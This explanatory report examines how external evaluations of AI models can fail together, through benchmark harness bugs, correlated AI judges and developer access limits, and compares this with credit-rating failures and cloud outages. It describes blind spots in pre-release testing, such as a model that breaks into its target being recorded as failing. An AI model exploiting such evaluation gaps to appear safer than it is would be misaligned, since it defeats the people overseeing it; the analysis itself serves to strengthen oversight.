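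In one of HAL's benchmarks, an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models both in a program written for this benchmark and in a general-purpose agent program. On the 41 tasks that use the airline's database, the general program scored 13 percentage points lower. A reader might have attributed this gap to the program's generality, but it arose because many of its conversations were never graded. The benchmark grades a conversation only if it formally ends, which happens when the agent calls a closing tool or the simulated customer answers with a stop signal. The general program often just sent a last message and quit, and the harness then stored a zero without checking the database. Only 51% of the general program's conversations received a grade, compared with 98% for the specialised program. When Liu graded the rest by the benchmark's own rule, the general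 program's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed.

Some of that gain doesn't reflect skill, because some tasks require no change to the database and the benchmark passes any agent that makes none. But in 23 of the ungraded conversations, which HAL had recorded as failures, the agent made a change that the task required and passed once Liu graded the conversation.

The fault affected models from several developers, though not equally. Inside the general program, regrading raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 52% to 60% and OpenAI's o4-mini from 18% to 38%. Comparing the developers' results would not have revealed the problem, since each score was believable for its model. In a hacking test, the same fault would be falsely reassuring, because a model that broke into its target and then ended the run in an unexpected way would appear to have failed.

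HAL also reported twice the true cost for 70 of 134 runs. Its logs recorded the same model call at two levels of the software, and the harness added them together. HAL lists one fifty-task run at $149.98 although it cost $74.99, and either price is plausible. Another fault could mislead anyone who reads transcripts to see how a model behaved. To work out the correct result, the grader ran the reference solution in the agent's environment, which added those steps to the agent's record. They appear in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent used no tools, but the record contains a complete correct solution.

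τ²-bench's command for regrading old conversations caused the largest change in scores. The command tells two recording modes apart by checking for one agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the tools the simulated user needed. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. The command warned about individual calls, but it raised no error and printed a score as usual.

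HAL's maintainers reproduced all three HAL errors within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but the archived numbers are unchanged. By early November, the maintainers of τ²-bench had not replied to Liu, and a volunteer's fix for the mode check was still awaiting approval. Liu's audit had also needed a correction, because its first version looked for the grader's steps only at the end of each record and classed 73 graded conversations as ungraded.

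Liu expects more such errors elsewhere, but bases this on how evaluation software works rather than on a survey. None of the four errors changes which generation of models is stronger. Nobody knows how common such errors are in the tests that METR, Irregular or AISI run before a release. Liu found these four in a few days using HAL's published records, but outsiders have no such records for a confidential test.

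Each error came from a mismatch between two components that were sensible on their own, such as a benchmark's rule for ending a conversation and a program that ended conversations differently. Evaluators who use Inspect with their own tasks may therefore make different mistakes of this kind, but those who run the same finished test with the same agent program will probably make the same ones.

### METR's correction of its time horizons

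METR has had to correct the time horizons that it publishes for many developers' models. To estimate a model's horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explained that until March 3, 2026, the calculation included a term that penalised large values of *b*, which made every model's curve slightly too flat.

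As a simplified example, suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. If *b* is 1, its horizon is 4 hours. If the fit lowers *b* to 0.8 but still passes through the same point, the horizon becomes 5.7 hours. METR's actual correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The same mistake had generally made the 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time, too short. One term in one organisation's calculation had therefore skewed both measures for the best models, regardless of who developed them.

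The mistake was smaller than the uncertainty METR already reported, which is often a factor of two in either direction. Other choices that apply to every model can matter more. Leaving out the public tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the difference shows how much a few tasks can influence the result.

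Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. He found that difficulty barely changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

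In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that METR's time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if its human completion times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ. The horizons' doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR's trend therefore seems much more robust than its estimate for any one model, but the decision to release a particular model depends more on that model's estimate.

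METR noted in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to such choices because fewer tasks were still hard enough for the models. The problem persisted in November, when METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

No measurement error by an external evaluator is publicly known to have changed a release decision. This is only weak evidence that none has, because outsiders can rarely tell how much weight a developer gave to a given result, and errors that made a model look safer than it was may still be undiscovered.

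### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Two evaluators might write separate tests but leave the scoring to AI judges. Their scores may not be independent even if the judges come from different companies, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would produce agreement a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which probably explains part of the difference. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer and for more accurate models.

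In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI models to judge which of two answers was better. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two styles of instruction each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. By the formula for correlated evaluators, they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The researchers then compared several groups of judges, including leading commercial models, on the same 400 pairs.

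| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weak judges to these three raised the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, but did not make it more accurate than the best three, so independence alone does not justify adding weaker judges. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the same three judges were right 71% of the time on average and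 their errors correlated at 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the judges' average.

These correlations may be too high, because the researchers count a judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with the dataset's label. When a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, every judge answers those items correctly, and the judges' remaining errors are independent. Judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would then show a correlation of about 0.36 without sharing any blind spots. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed their estimate for the ten open-weight judges, but those judges made so many real mistakes that a few bad labels would matter less.

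Researchers also disagree about how much of the overlap comes from hard questions. Zinner (2026) analysed 27,842 test items in a small independent working paper, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* The models' median chance-corrected agreement was 0.498, but almost no correlation remained after adjustment for each item's difficulty. However, that kind of difficulty estimate is based on the models' own results, so a question that every model misses because of a shared blind spot also counts as difficult. Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from the weaker judges instead, and the correlation among the leading judges barely changed on the main dataset.

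The distinction affects the remedy because adding judges of the same quality helps with hard cases but not with a flaw they all share. The same is true of evaluators.

Using a different type of judge doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, on scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the main decision model's confident errors. The study could not determine whether the cause was similar training, an overly literal reading of the criteria, or unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. If it was unwritten conventions, the fault lies partly in the criteria, and two evaluators using the same scoring guide would share it whatever judges they chose.

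In a larger comparison with people, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (*Second Opinions or Echoes?*, 2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did. But the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. All eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and they missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

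According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), models that read each other's reviews gave more similar ratings, but these were no closer to the human ratings. The researchers also asked nine models to decide whether to accept each paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when given AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when given human reviews. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more diverse set of models and measures to discourage conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

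That study uses human opinion as its standard, and its main measure of missed weaknesses gives no credit for good points that only an AI raised. The humans may sometimes have been wrong. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts by every measure they could construct. Both findings could be true if one AI judge is at least as good as one human, but a second AI judge adds much less than a second human would. Evaluators who replace human scorers with AI could then each improve their own results and still become less useful as checks on one another.

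### Limits that the developer sets

Evaluators with different harnesses, judges and staff still have to reach an unreleased model through its developer. Axios reported that researchers often get a single rate-limited connection, which they share with other testers. They soon reach its cap and can't run large evaluations before release. The same restriction can lead all the evaluators to miss a danger, even if none of them makes a mistake.

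Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, and four evaluators share a connection that allows 2,000 runs before the launch. With 500 runs each, every evaluator has a 39% chance of seeing the behaviour. The chance that all four miss it is 13.5%, the same as for a single evaluator making all 2,000 runs. If each of the four could make 2,000 runs, the chance that all four missed it would be about 0.03%. These figures assume that all four are looking for the same behaviour. If only one is, the chance of missing it with 500 runs is 61%.

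A cap also makes models look less capable on tasks they solve only occasionally. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at a task has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, but a more than 99% chance in a hundred. A criminal may have months to make those attempts. Testers with only days may also have to use instructions and tools they developed for older models, which could hide what the new one can do.

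If a developer gives every evaluator a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, and the evaluators' harnesses count refusals as failed attempts, they will all report low ability. A helpful-only model avoids this, but evaluators depend on the developer to supply one. A technical fault in the connection to the model, such as cutting off long answers, would also affect all of them.

Most of these limits lead to false reassurance, because less access usually means fewer chances to see a model succeed or misbehave. Evaluators can publish how many attempts they made, how long they had and which version they tested, so that readers can recognise a shared restriction. But they can't tell from their own results what they would have found with more access. Embedded evaluators may be able to find out if the developer lets them start earlier and use its own connections to the model.

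## The comparison with credit rating agencies

Finance had a large common-mode failure among outside evaluators before the 2008 financial crisis. Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the leading agencies gave their highest grade to thousands of mortgage securities that they later downgraded to junk. They also made narrower technical mistakes that resemble setup errors in AI testing. Senators, regulators and a court later obtained internal records about these failures, so outsiders can trace what went wrong, which is seldom possible for a confidential test of an AI model.

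### Who pays the agencies and why their grades carried force

An agency gives each debt a letter grade, from AAA (Aaa at Moody's) for the safest down to C. Investors call the grades from AAA to BBB "investment grade" and anything lower "junk". In *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, Levin (2010) presented the results of a Senate investigation into the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). He said the historical expected loss rate was under 0.05% for AAA investments and under 1% for BBB.

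The borrower, or the bank that arranges the deal, pays for the rating. Levin compared this to a team paying the referee's salary. The conflict of interest grew as banks invented more complicated products, because the three largest agencies doubled their revenue between 2002 and 2007, mostly by rating these products. By early 2007, rating them brought in 53% of Moody's revenue, according to a press report cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*.

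Government rules made credit ratings hard to ignore. From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used the ratings of three recognised agencies in its rule on how much capital brokers must hold. By 2000 it had recognised only four more, and it never specified how an agency could qualify. Other rules based a bank's required capital on the ratings of its investments, and some pension funds could not hold junk-rated bonds at all. An investor who disagreed with a downgrade might therefore still have to sell.

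Ten agencies were registered with the SEC at the end of 2024, but three issue most ratings. SEC (2025) counted 2.1 million outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, of which S&P had 50.0%, Moody's 31.7% and Fitch 12.5%, or 94.15% together. More than three quarters of all ratings are for government debt, where the three have almost the entire market. The table shows the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, H, calculated from the SEC's figures, including those for other kinds of debt.

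| Ratings outstanding at the end of 2023 | S&P, Moody's and Fitch together | H | Equivalent number of equal-sized agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 94.2% | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| All except government debt | 78.6% | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.2% | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Insurance companies | 58.6% | 0.25 | 4.0 |

Pooling all kinds of debt therefore makes the market for rating asset-backed securities, which include mortgage securities, look more concentrated than it is. In AI evaluation, pooling the risk areas has the opposite effect.

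### How thousands of mortgage securities failed together

To create a mortgage security, a bank pooled a large number of home loans and sold claims on the borrowers' payments. It divided the claims into slices called tranches. Holders of the senior tranche got their money first, while holders of the lower tranches absorbed the first losses. The senior tranche could therefore be much safer than the average loan in the pool, as long as not too many borrowers defaulted at once.

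Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and a loan in default pays nothing. The senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is 0.08%, which is less than a hundredth of the chance that a single loan defaults.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, which makes every borrower more likely to default. If each loan has a 30% chance of default in a slump and 7.8% otherwise, the average is still 10%. But in a slump more than 20 loans will almost certainly default, and the senior tranche's overall risk rises to 9.8%.

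| Chance of default in a slump | Chance of default otherwise | Correlation between the defaults of two loans | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.08% |
| 20% | 8.9% | 0.01 | 4.4% |
| 30% | 7.8% | 0.05 | 9.8% |

The individual loans are equally risky in all three rows. A correlation of only 0.05 makes the senior tranche, which was supposed to be safer than the loans, about as likely to lose money as one of them.

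Banks then repeated the procedure with lower-rated securities. They combined securities such as the BBB tranches of 100 mortgage pools into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) and divided its income into new tranches, some of which again received AAA grades. In the example, suppose each of 100 pools has a lower tranche that loses everything once 20 loans default, which happens about 10% of the time. An analyst who assumes the pools are independent, perhaps because the houses are in different states, will put the chance that more than 20 of these tranches fail at less than 0.1%. But if a national slump causes the defaults, nearly all 100 tranches fail together, so the chance is about 10%. The CDO's senior tranche would then lose money even if it were protected against the first 90 failures.

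The agencies' models underestimated how often mortgage securities would fail together. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, found the same mistake among policy makers, who "thought risk had been diversified when, in fact, it had been concentrated." Levin put more emphasis on the agencies' error in estimating the average default rate. They had long records for traditional 30-year mortgages, of which 1–2% defaulted, but little data on the riskier loans that were replacing them. The two errors are hard to separate, because many of the new borrowers could keep up with their payments only by refinancing, and they lost that option at about the same time, when house prices stopped rising.

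These assumptions affected thousands of ratings. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. In 2006 and 2007, Moody's and S&P each rated about 10,000 of them. The two agencies announced mass downgrades within days of each other in July 2007. On January 30, 2008, S&P downgraded more than 8,000 securities. By April 2010, 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007 had fallen to junk.

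An investor who insisted on two AAA ratings got little extra protection. In April 2007, both Moody's and S&P rated the top four tranches of a CDO called Vertical AAA, and six months later both downgraded it. An S&P analyst, annoyed that the bank would not cooperate, had written to colleagues that such deals were "likely not to perform", but S&P rated the CDO anyway. That looks more like a conflict of interest than an honest mistake, so a shared modelling assumption does not fully explain this case.

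S&P defended itself by saying that, like many others, it had not foreseen how fast and how far the housing market would fall, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. This is plausible for the early ratings. But in July 2006 S&P adopted a new model that projected much higher default rates and required 40% more protection for BBB subprime securities. S&P used the model for new deals but did not retest the old ones, and Moody's did the same after strengthening its own model. By then both agencies had good reason to doubt ratings that investors still relied on.

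### The coding error in Moody's model

The closest parallel to a setup error in AI testing involved a different product, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), which the Dutch bank ABN Amro invented in 2006. Jagot (2012) explained how it worked in the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*. In effect, a CPDO sold insurance against defaults by large companies. It could take on up to 15 times the risk of the investors' original stake, and after losses it increased its bets, up to that limit, to win the money back. ABN Amro compared this to a gambler who doubles the stakes after losing.

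Moody's had no model for such a product, so it wrote one, and by the end of 2006 it had rated notes from twelve CPDO issuers. In January 2007, while Moody's was working on another deal, its model and the investment bank's model produced different results. A Moody's analyst in New York traced the difference to a coding error in Moody's model. SEC (2010) reported that the error had raised the model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven of the twelve issuers. A notch is one step on the detailed rating scale, and three notches separate Aaa from Aa3. The affected notes had a face value of just under $1 billion. The error did not affect the twelfth issuer's rating because its notes had a different structure.

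This was a common-mode failure, since correcting one piece of code beforehand would have prevented all eleven wrong results. Like the scoring errors on AI leaderboards, it produced believable numbers and triggered no warning. Comparing the eleven issuers with each other would not have revealed the error, because it had pushed all of them in the same direction. Moody's found it only because someone else had built a separate model of the same deal.

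In January a member of Moody's European rating committee suggested accepting more lenient assumptions rather than allowing "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug." Moody's corrected the code on February 12 but left the ratings unchanged. On April 27 the committee voted against any downgrades. The notes were performing well, so members saw no way to justify a downgrade without announcing the error. They also worried about bad publicity and about the investors who had relied on the ratings, and they did not want to lend support to a competitor that had criticised Moody's CPDO ratings. The competitor had raised doubts, as a second evaluator should, but the rivalry gave Moody's another reason not to admit the error.

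The committee began to downgrade the notes in January 2008. It cited market conditions and did not disclose the error. The *Financial Times* revealed the error that May, sixteen months after it was discovered. Moody's then investigated, acknowledged that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and dismissed three senior managers.

The SEC decided not to bring a fraud case because the committee had met in France and the UK, and it was unclear whether US law applied. In its report, it warned all agencies to enforce effective internal controls. Moody's had applied for SEC registration in June 2007 with a document promising never to hold back a rating action because of the effect on Moody's. The executive who certified the application did not know that the committee had just held one back for that reason.

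### The bank's figures in Standard & Poor's rating

S&P also gave CPDOs its highest grade, AAA, and Jagot's judgment shows how much of the supposedly independent rating came from ABN Amro, the bank selling them. To earn an AAA, a CPDO had to default in less than 0.728% of simulations. ABN Amro employed two former S&P staff and had a good idea of how S&P would run the test, so it worked out in advance inputs that would pass.

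Volatility, which measures how sharply the price of insurance against company defaults moves, was a crucial input. Higher volatility made the CPDO more likely to fail. S&P had assumed 35% for a similar product, but ABN Amro told it in five written messages that the historical average was 15%. S&P could easily have calculated the true figure, which was 28% or 29%, but it accepted the bank's number. Jagot found that without this error S&P would have had no rational basis for an AAA rating.

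S&P's model was not independent either, because S&P had not finished building its own and used one it had modified from ABN Amro's model for an earlier product. Both companies' models treated company defaults and the price of insurance against them as unrelated, although the price rises when investors expect more defaults. This omission made CPDOs look safer. It may also explain why, oddly, CPDOs did better in the simulations when the long-term price of default insurance was higher.

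This is a case of false redundancy. Investors could see that a bank and a rating agency agreed about the risk, but this was weak evidence because the agency had used the bank's figure in a model based on the bank's code. The discrepancy that exposed the error at Moody's could appear because the two models were different. If S&P had compared its results with ABN Amro's, any flaw it had inherited from the bank would have affected both.

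S&P also made mistakes of its own. It assumed that the price of default insurance would stay low for one year, although it knew that the CPDO would fail the AAA test if prices stayed low for two. By October 2006 it had decided that the volatility assumption should be 25%. On October 31 it nevertheless gave an AAA rating to a new version of the CPDO that would have failed at 25% volatility. It ran no simulations because it regarded the new version as a copy of an older one.

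Thirteen local councils bought about A$16 million of these notes and later sued. Jagot found that the AAA rating was decisive for each of them. When the product collapsed in October 2008, the councils got back less than 10% of their principal. Jagot held S&P, ABN Amro and the firm that had sold them the notes each liable for a third of the loss. Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims* reported, after an appeal to the full court, that the councils could collect.

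Moody's and S&P both gave CPDOs their top grade, Moody's partly because of a coding error and S&P partly because of a false volatility figure. Unrelated faults also caused student-written programs to fail together in Knight and Leveson's experiment. But chance may not fully explain why both agencies' ratings were too high. Banks had reason to challenge low grades, just as AI developers have reason to recheck false alarms, so errors that raised a rating probably lasted longer than errors that lowered one.

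### Which parts of the analogy hold for AI evaluators

A few organisations do most of the work in both credit rating and external AI evaluation. Within a single risk area, an AI developer may have fewer evaluators to choose from than a bank had rating agencies when it needed a mortgage security rated. Moody's and S&P often rated the same security, so a disagreement could at least alert investors to a problem, but two AI evaluators seldom answer the same question about the same model.

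Irregular works for developers commercially, so like the rating agencies it is paid by its clients. Developers don't pay government institutes such as UK AISI, and METR depends mainly on donors. However, developers have a kind of control that bond issuers lack. An agency can rate a company's bonds from published accounts without being invited, and Levin quoted a journalist who wrote of the agencies in 1995 that "You can't control them, and you can't escape them." An AI evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, even if the developer isn't paying.

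Changing who pays might not have prevented the cover-up at Moody's, which the SEC attributed mainly to fear for the agency's reputation. Nonprofits and government institutes also have reputations to protect. So far, AI evaluators have handled known errors better. METR published the mistake in its time-horizon calculation along with corrected results. Irregular told other developers about its open connection within days of learning of it, but took much longer to tell the public.

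Rating agencies shared methods with one another, and AI evaluators may share more of them. Moody's wrote its own CPDO model, while METR, Apollo Research and AISI all build on the same harness. Evaluators also depend on developers for facts, as S&P depended on ABN Amro. METR had to ask Anthropic whether Claude had trained on METR's public tasks. S&P could have checked the bank's volatility figure with a simple calculation, but an evaluator without access to the training data has no comparable way to check a developer's answer. Agencies and evaluators also both judge new products with little history. The agencies had decades of data on ordinary mortgages and almost none on the loans that led to their failures, and evaluators face a similar problem whenever a new generation of models behaves differently from the last.

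An AAA rating summarized a complicated investment in three letters, and ABN Amro could aim for the numerical pass mark behind it. AI evaluators usually report several measurements with explanations and reservations rather than a single grade, so readers can't apply the results as mechanically as a rating. This makes it harder to design a model that only just passes, but also harder to tell whether two evaluators disagree.

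Fewer outsiders act directly on AI evaluations than on credit ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote that major firms and investors "blindly relied on credit rating agencies", and the Australian councils could hardly have analysed a CPDO themselves. The main user of an AI evaluation is often the developer, which runs many tests of its own and knows the model better than the evaluator does. A wrong result from an external evaluator is therefore less likely to be the only evidence behind a decision. However, the public is more exposed than investors were, because people can't opt out of the consequences of a dangerous model's release the way investors could refuse to buy a security.

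The analogy is weakest on regulatory force. When S&P cut its CPDO rating from AAA to BBB+ in February 2008, the firm that had sold notes to the councils still held about A$26 million of them. Its investment policy barred it from keeping them at the lower rating, so it sold them to its parent company and lost nearly A$16 million. If many investors have such rules, one agency's correction can force them all to sell at once. AI evaluators' results rarely bind anyone. For example, METR's correction of its time horizons did not require any developer to withdraw a model.

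An error in an AI evaluation therefore spreads less automatically than a wrong rating did, but a developer can also ignore a correct warning. If governments required a satisfactory outside evaluation before a release, warnings would be harder to ignore, but AI evaluators would also be in a position much closer to that of the rating agencies before 2008.

### What the reforms changed

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US Congress told regulators to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules. This removed much of the ratings' official force, but investors and other institutions had written ratings into their own rules. According to an Open Banker opinion piece sympathetic to smaller agencies, CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the US, accepts ratings from only S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programmes. Insurers still commonly use ratings to work out how much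 capital they need. Repealing the law that made an evaluator's grades important is evidently not enough to end people's dependence on them.

Congress also gave the SEC more power over how the agencies operate. The SEC now examines every registered agency each year. In one round, examiners found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods (Carrier Management, 2013). A small agency later scrapped a performance measurement system that examiners thought rewarded analysts for speed without regard to quality. But in 2024, examiners still saw apparent deficiencies in the agency's processes and controls. Agencies must also publish their rating histories, which lets outsiders compare old ratings with what happened later.

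The SEC is not allowed to regulate the content of ratings or the methods behind them, and its staff do not assess the quality of an agency's models. In April 2010, Levin said the bills before Congress would lift a ban on evaluating the models. Under the present rules, an examiner could object if an agency skipped its own procedure for validating a model or let a committee consider the agency's reputation. Such an examination might have exposed the cover-up at Moody's, but the original coding error could still have gone undetected if Moody's had followed its procedures and missed it.

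The European Union tried to change which agencies issuers choose. Regulation Tomorrow explains that an issuer planning to use two or more agencies should consider one with less than 10% of the EU market, and must document its decision if it doesn't appoint one. EU rules adopted in 2013 also require two independent ratings for structured products such as mortgage securities. For products that repackage existing securitised debt, as many CDOs did, the rules generally limit an agency to four years of rating new deals based on the same originator's assets. This rotation brings in an agency that has not already defended the earlier ratings. A second rating is less useful if both agencies accept the same wrong figure from the issuer, as S&P accepted one from ABN Amro.

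The three largest agencies have lost market share slowly. They had 98.8% of outstanding US ratings in 2007, 96.5% in 2012 and 94.15% at the end of 2023. In the UK, which inherited the EU rules, their share of the market fell from 92.1% in 2021 to 91.6% in 2024, according to the *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. Smaller agencies have done much better in asset-backed securities, where DBRS and Kroll (KBRA) together had almost a third of US ratings at the end of 2023. Part of that share came from DBRS reclassifying ratings it had previously counted as government debt.

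New competitors still struggle to get established. In August 2026 the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones, a small agency, to rate asset-backed and government securities, though the agency expects to resolve the SEC's concerns (Egan-Jones, 2026). The same month, *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q* (Bancroft, 2026) reported that Fitch still led in rating both mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities, the part of the market where smaller agencies had made the most progress.

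## The comparison with cloud outages and shared software

Cloud providers and makers of widely used software also serve many clients from a single system, so one faulty setting can stop thousands of companies at once. Suppliers have published technical accounts that trace some of these failures almost minute by minute. Engineers have had years to try out ways of limiting the damage, and evaluators could adopt some of them.

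### Regions and the control systems behind them

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage in regions such as Northern Virginia. Each region has several availability zones, which are groups of data centres with their own power and network connections. A service that runs in two zones should survive a fire in one of them, and one that runs in two regions should survive the loss of a whole region.

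This arrangement protects against faults confined to one zone. But the zones in a region also share control systems that place new servers, route traffic and authorize logins. Clients don't choose these systems and rarely see them. Amazon's own services use them too, so two products that look separate can fail for the same reason.

### How three independent copies disabled a database

The AWS outage of October 20, 2025 (late on October 19 in Seattle) began in a control system for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need for their own record-keeping. Computers find DynamoDB by name, and the domain name system (DNS) translates that name into the addresses of machines that can answer. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the DNS Planner regularly drew up new lists of addresses, or plans. Three copies of a second program, the DNS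 Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS ran the copies independently in three zones, so that the others could carry on if one broke down. They then interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and started to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest.
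3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the latest plan with its own old one. Its only check of the plan's age was by then out of date.
4. The second Enactor finished by deleting old plans, including the one now in use. DynamoDB's name no longer led to any machine, and the inconsistent records prevented all three Enactors from repairing it.

Running three copies of the Enactor protected DynamoDB against a broken machine, but not against a flaw in the logic they shared. A single Enactor could not have failed this way, because the fault occurred only when two were working at different speeds.

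Engineers found the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the start. But the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours because other systems had developed problems in the meantime. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines through short leases. Servers already running carried on, but the leases expired. When the database came back, EC2 tried to renew so many leases at once that they expired again before it finished. AWS had no established procedure for this situation.

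Later that morning, EC2 could start new servers again, but their network settings arrived late. As a result, an automatic health check marked some working equipment as faulty and took it out of service. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. Nuclear engineers would call the flaw in the Enactors a common cause and the failures that followed it a cascade.

InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage affected most AWS services in the company's most popular region. heise online's *AWS Outage* reported that the messaging app Signal was down for hours. Briefly's *AWS Disruption Exposes Fragility in Critical Cloud Infrastructure*, an aggregator's summary, says the outage affected thousands of companies in more than 60 countries but doesn't explain the count. Clients that kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, so geographic redundancy did help.

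Using another region didn't help everyone. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, could not run queries in any region if they used one common type of login, because Redshift looked up their permissions through a system in Northern Virginia. A company that had deliberately kept all its data in Europe could therefore still have depended on Virginia.

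### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors clients' computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces Falcon's failure to a mismatch in the number of inputs. In February 2024, the company added a type of detection rule defined as having 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This made no difference at first because every rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to read it. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value there. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, its attempt to read the missing input crashed the whole computer.

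The faulty file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In that time it crashed about 8.5 million machines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that this was under 1% of all Windows devices by Microsoft's count, but the crashes severely disrupted hospitals and airlines. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

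CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule repeatedly, but its checks all missed the same problem. The automated tests all allowed any value in the 21st position. A separate program, the Content Validator, examined each file before release, but it was also designed on the assumption that Falcon would receive 21 inputs. More checks with the same assumption would not have helped, so this was false redundancy within one company.

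The file contained configuration data, which CrowdStrike used to deliver new rules quickly without changing the program's code. The company did not release these updates in stages. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the machines that crashed, and waited before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and lets clients choose when and where they receive such updates.

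### A longer outage in 2026

Microsoft 365, which includes email and office software, had an outage on November 12 and 13, 2026, that lasted longer than the AWS outage. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives its length as 23 hours and 50 minutes and ranks it among the biggest in the service's history. Microsoft's preliminary report did not count the affected users, so it is hard to call the outage larger than the AWS one. An earlier Microsoft outage began on August 31, and email and several other services had still not fully recovered about 48 hours later, according to the email software company Messageware. Microsoft explained little about the cause of that earlier outage.

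The November failure came from a fix that Microsoft had installed in July on its gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to services such as email. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fix passed its load tests and ran worldwide without trouble for more than three months. The tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, but the defect was worse on machines with more cores.

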